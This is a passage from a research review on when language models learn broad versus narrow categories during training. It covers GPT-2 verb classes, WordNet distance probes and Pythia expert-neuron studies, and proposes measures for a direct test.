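The order in which categories appear depends partly on how much each distinction improves prediction. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct word. An untrained model spreads its probability over about 170 words. Narrowing these to the 40 words in the correct broad category reduces the error by log(170/40) = 1.45. Narrowing those 40 to the 20 in the correct subcategory reduces it by log 2 = 0.69, as does narrowing the 20 to 10.

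This explains why the broad category came first, but not why the middle ones came before the narrow ones. The grammar provides more clues to the middle categories than to the narrow ones, since two of the preceding words indicate the correct subcategory of 20 and only one indicates the correct subcategory of 10. Natural text may be similar, because more words suggest that a sentence is about an animal than suggest that it is about a poodle.

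Because total probabilities favour the broad category, dividing each subcategory's probability by that of the category directly above it would be a fairer way to measure the order. Both ratios start at one half, so researchers could compare when each begins to rise.

Categories can also fade after they form. Most long contexts occur only once in a model's training text, so each has a single correct next word. For balanced data of this kind, the theory of *neural collapse* predicts that prolonged training makes the representations of contexts with different answers equally far apart, however similar their meanings. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with 800 inputs, such as an identification number followed by "dark red" and "small circle". The correct output was one of eight labels, here "red circle", and nothing in the labels indicated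 that a red circle resembles a red square.

After 30 passes through the data, the toy models' representations grouped inputs that shared a colour or a shape. This grouping weakened over 10,000 passes, especially in larger models, as the representations became closer to equally far apart. Colours and shapes do not form a hierarchy, and large language models rarely see the same text thousands of times, so their categories may never fade like this. But someone who examined only the finished toy models could wrongly conclude that they had never grouped the inputs by meaning.

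### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for an order in which categories appear in models trained on ordinary web text. They followed GPT-2 small through 450 checkpoints over 400,000 training steps. Their categories were classes of verbs, such as verbs like "give" and "sell", where the phrase after "to" names a recipient, and verbs like "go" and "walk", where it names a destination.

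They collected sentences that contain these verbs, cut each one off after "to the", and recorded the model's probabilities for the next word. For each verb, they averaged the probabilities over all its sentences. They then compared every two verbs using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p and q are the probabilities of a word after the two verbs, m is the average of p and q, and each sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two verbs lead to identical predictions and log 2 (about 0.69) if the predictions have no words in common.

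If the model learns verb classes first, its representation of "give" should differ from that of "go" before it differs from that of "sell". If it learns individual verbs first, the representations of "give" and "sell" should start out different and become more alike as the model learns what the verbs share.

For verbs with "to", the model distinguished verbs of giving from verbs of motion 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ. Jian and Manning also used "with" to contrast verbs like "speak" and "meet" with verbs like "spray" and "load". In that comparison, differences between the classes and within them began at the same time. Three training runs with different random starting weights gave the same pattern.

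The lead of 50 steps is weak evidence by itself. It may span only one or two checkpoints, and the two measures are not equally sensitive. Jian and Manning detected differences between classes with a significance test, which can pick up a tiny difference if it is consistent across many verbs. They detected differences within a class by looking for a rise in the average divergence. The absence of an early stage with only individual differences is stronger evidence.

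They also built a baseline that counts which words occur near each verb in the training text. In this baseline, verbs of giving first became less alike and then more alike, and the classes separated only in this second stage. Chance could produce much of the early difference. If two verbs can each take the same 100 nouns equally often, ten sentences with each verb will have only about one noun in common, so the verbs look different in the counts until there is much more data. GPT-2, by contrast, uses the same weights for all verbs, so what it learns from "give" also changes its predictions for "sell".

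The result is evidence that a model learns a broad class of verbs before the individual verbs in it, which is one step of a hierarchy. But these classes have no everyday names, so the result is not evidence about whether a model learns "animal", "dog" or "poodle" first.

### Nouns in models trained on ordinary text

A limited search found no study that uses checkpoints of a model trained on ordinary text to measure separately when the model learns superordinate, basic and subordinate nouns. Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B through training, but nearly all their categories were superordinate. Two other studies include more than one level but don't measure the timing of each separately.

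Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how well hidden states reflect distances in WordNet. They fitted a linear map B so that, for any two nouns with hidden states h₁ and h₂,

‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² ≈ number of WordNet links between the nouns

One study used 35,352 WordNet noun entries to test a map that predicts distances between words. It scored the map by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances for words left out of the fitting. The score rose during the training of a Pythia model. The highest score in any layer was 0.29 for the fully trained Pythia 1.4B and 0.41 for the larger Llama 2 13B.

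A single score for the whole of WordNet mostly reflects broad categories, because two random nouns seldom belong to the same narrow one. Suppose 1,000 nouns form ten superordinate categories, each with ten basic-level categories of ten nouns:

| Closest category that the two nouns share | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic level | 4,500 | 0.9% |
| Superordinate level | 45,000 | 9.0% |
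| None | 450,000 | 90.1% |

If a map recovered the superordinate categories perfectly and nothing else, its distances would still have a rank correlation above 0.99 with the true ones. WordNet is much less regular, but there too the correlation could rise early because of broad categories and hardly change when narrower ones appear. A simple way to look for an order would be to calculate the correlation separately for pairs that share a basic-level category, pairs that share only a superordinate one, and pairs that share neither.

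Some of the score also comes from the words themselves. For example, "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and also share a word. Orhan and colleagues applied the same method to models that process sound. Those trained on music scored about as well as those trained on English speech, so the sounds of the words must have been enough to produce that score.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*. They used seven checkpoints of three Pythia models and ten categories with four members each, such as "animal" with "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah". They had another language model write sentences containing each word, then looked for *expert neurons*, single units whose activity distinguishes a word's sentences from sentences about other things.

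In the largest fully trained model, 42% of the expert neurons that the four animals shared were also expert neurons for "animal". The figure was 0.6% for four random words and 8% for four words from another category, such as kinds of clothing. Across the ten categories, each matched with its own members, the figure ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports.

The pattern became stable around step 4,000 of 143,000. The team examined only three earlier checkpoints, at steps 1, 512 and 1,000, so they could have missed an order that arose between steps 1,000 and 4,000. They also measured how much each broad category had in common with its members, not when either appeared. The two levels might share neurons because sentences about animals often mention dogs and cats, and the comparisons with mismatched words do not rule out this explanation.

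Step 4,000 corresponds to about 8 billion tokens, but Pythia's word vectors settle much later. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared each word's vector at every checkpoint with its final version. The vectors began to approach their final directions well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. The models began to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", earlier, by about 100 million tokens.

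The team interprets this as grammar maturing before meaning. But a vector can keep moving long after it has begun to reflect a category. If every word vector rotated in the same way, for example, the angles between them, and therefore the categories, would stay the same. Results from the expert neurons suggest that something like this may happen, since the hierarchy seems to settle long before the vectors do. To find when a category appears, researchers should compare the vectors of different words at the same checkpoint, not each word's vector with its final version.

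The different levels may also appear at nearly the same time. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked interpretable features across checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training). They found that most features began to form around the same point, and that more complex patterns emerged later. Researchers may therefore need many early checkpoints to see which level comes first.

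### When a model can state a fact

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 91 tasks throughout training. The models first learned to copy text, then to perform many simple operations on words and letters and to find facts in a passage. Logical operations and simple world knowledge followed, and multi-step arithmetic came later still. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

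A model has to state that a dog is an animal in the same way that it states other world knowledge, such as the capital of a country. This suggests that models learn to state category membership fairly late, but the test may account for part of the delay. Liu and colleagues showed the model a few worked examples and counted only exact answers. A model that already connects "dog" with "animal" would fail such a test until it could also follow the examples. Comparing the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer would avoid this problem.

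The order also depends on the choice of threshold. It was consistent when the team dated each skill by the first checkpoint that reached a fixed accuracy, but not when they used a fraction of the model's best accuracy on that task. Suppose a model scores 40% on questions about "dog" at step 500 and 60% at step 2,000, and eventually reaches 100%. On questions about "animal", it scores 30% at step 700 and 40% at step 1,000, and never exceeds 50%. A fixed threshold of 40% puts "dog" first, at step 500, but a threshold of 60% of the best score puts "animal" first, at step 700.

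### Why grammar can run the other way

Studies of sentence structure often find that models learn small units before large ones. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained GPT-2 models on strings of symbols from invented grammars. In these grammars, a few symbols form a small unit, two or three small units form a larger one, and so on for six steps, giving strings of up to 729 symbols. During training, the models' hidden states came to represent the units at every level, the smallest first.

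*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a similar pattern in natural text, using a model that generates text by filling in masked words. As training went on, the model's output stayed coherent over longer stretches.

These results are consistent with the ones about categories, because the two kinds of tree represent different things. In a sentence tree, the top is the whole sentence and the bottom is its words. A model has to combine information from many positions to recognise a large unit, which is easier once it recognises the smaller units. In a category tree, the top is a property that many words share. A model can learn that "poodle" behaves like other animal words without first learning what distinguishes poodles from terriers.

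### Comparison with children

Some evidence from children fits the same combination of broad distinctions and basic-level names. In Mandler's studies, infants distinguished animals from vehicles but not dogs from rabbits, although studies with pictures found the opposite order. Young children mostly use basic-level names like "dog". Children also overgeneralise in ways that would follow from learning broad categories first; for example, they may attribute legs to animals that have none.

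A language model could show the same combination for other reasons. Infants see and handle things before they know their names, whereas a language model has only text. Name frequencies also differ. In Rogers and McClelland's recordings, one mother always used her most frequent basic-level name more often than the superordinate one, but a collection of encyclopedia articles might use "animal" or "plant" more often than many basic-level names. A child and a model could therefore learn names in different orders even if both learned the most frequent names first. Training one copy of a model on speech to children and another on encyclopedia text would show how much the order depends on the source of the text.

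Orhan and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 10,000 times as much data as children before the corresponding language structures appear. One of their speech models needed about a billion words to represent vowel sounds well, while a child hears about 10 million words in the first year.

### A direct test

In a direct test, volunteers would name pictures from many branches of the hierarchy, and researchers would treat the name most of them used for each picture as the basic-level one. The researchers would then count how often each name occurs in the model's training text, counting the different meanings of words like "crane" separately.

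"Dog" and "poodle" differ too much in frequency in ordinary text, but researchers can match names of similar frequency from different branches. "Eagle", for example, is a subordinate name that is probably more common than basic-level names like "xylophone". With enough names, researchers could estimate how frequency affects when a model learns a word, then check whether the model learns basic-level names earlier than expected from their frequency. They would also need to match the number of tokens in each name.

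Each of the three orders needs its own measure:

- To time distinctions, researchers could write short descriptions of things without naming them and record the hidden state at the end of each. A simple classifier would try to tell animals from plants, dogs from birds and poodles from terriers, using the same number of descriptions for each contrast. They would compare its accuracy with that of a classifier that sees only which words the descriptions contain, because those words may already give the answer away.
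- To time names, they could take real sentences in which the name comes next and calculate log P(name | context) − log P(name), where P(name) is the model's average probability for the name in random contexts. This difference stays near zero while a model has learned only that "dog" is a common word.
- To time statements, they could test two facts together. They would add the log probabilities of "animal" after "a dog is a kind of" and "plant" after "an oak is a kind of", then subtract the log probabilities of the two wrong combinations. A general preference for the word "animal" cancels out. Reversed statements, such as "an animal is a kind of dog", would show whether the model knows which category contains the other.

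The GPT-2 models that Jian and Manning used would be a good place to start, because their training text is public and they have several runs with many early checkpoints. More runs would help rule out chance agreement, since if two events were equally likely to come first, three runs would all agree on the order a quarter of the time, but six would agree only 3% of the time. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained GPT-2 models from 48 random starting points, tested them on grammar and other language skills every 100 steps, and found a correlation of 0.74 between models in the order they acquired these skills.

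The researchers should measure the gaps between levels as well as their order, because a basic level need not change which distinction comes first. In the earlier tree of 15 words, placing "dog" closer to "poodle" than to "animal" changed the eigenvalues of the splits but not their order. If learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, as it approximately is to the singular value in Saxe and colleagues' network, the relative learning times are:

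| Split | Equal steps | With a basic level |
|---|---|---|
| Between superordinates | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Between basic-level categories | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| Between subordinates | 1.87 | 2.76 |

If a model has a basic level, it should learn to distinguish dogs from birds almost as soon as it distinguishes animals from plants, then take much longer to distinguish poodles from terriers. In branches where people treat "bird" or "tree" as basic, the long delay should come before the model distinguishes kinds of birds or trees.
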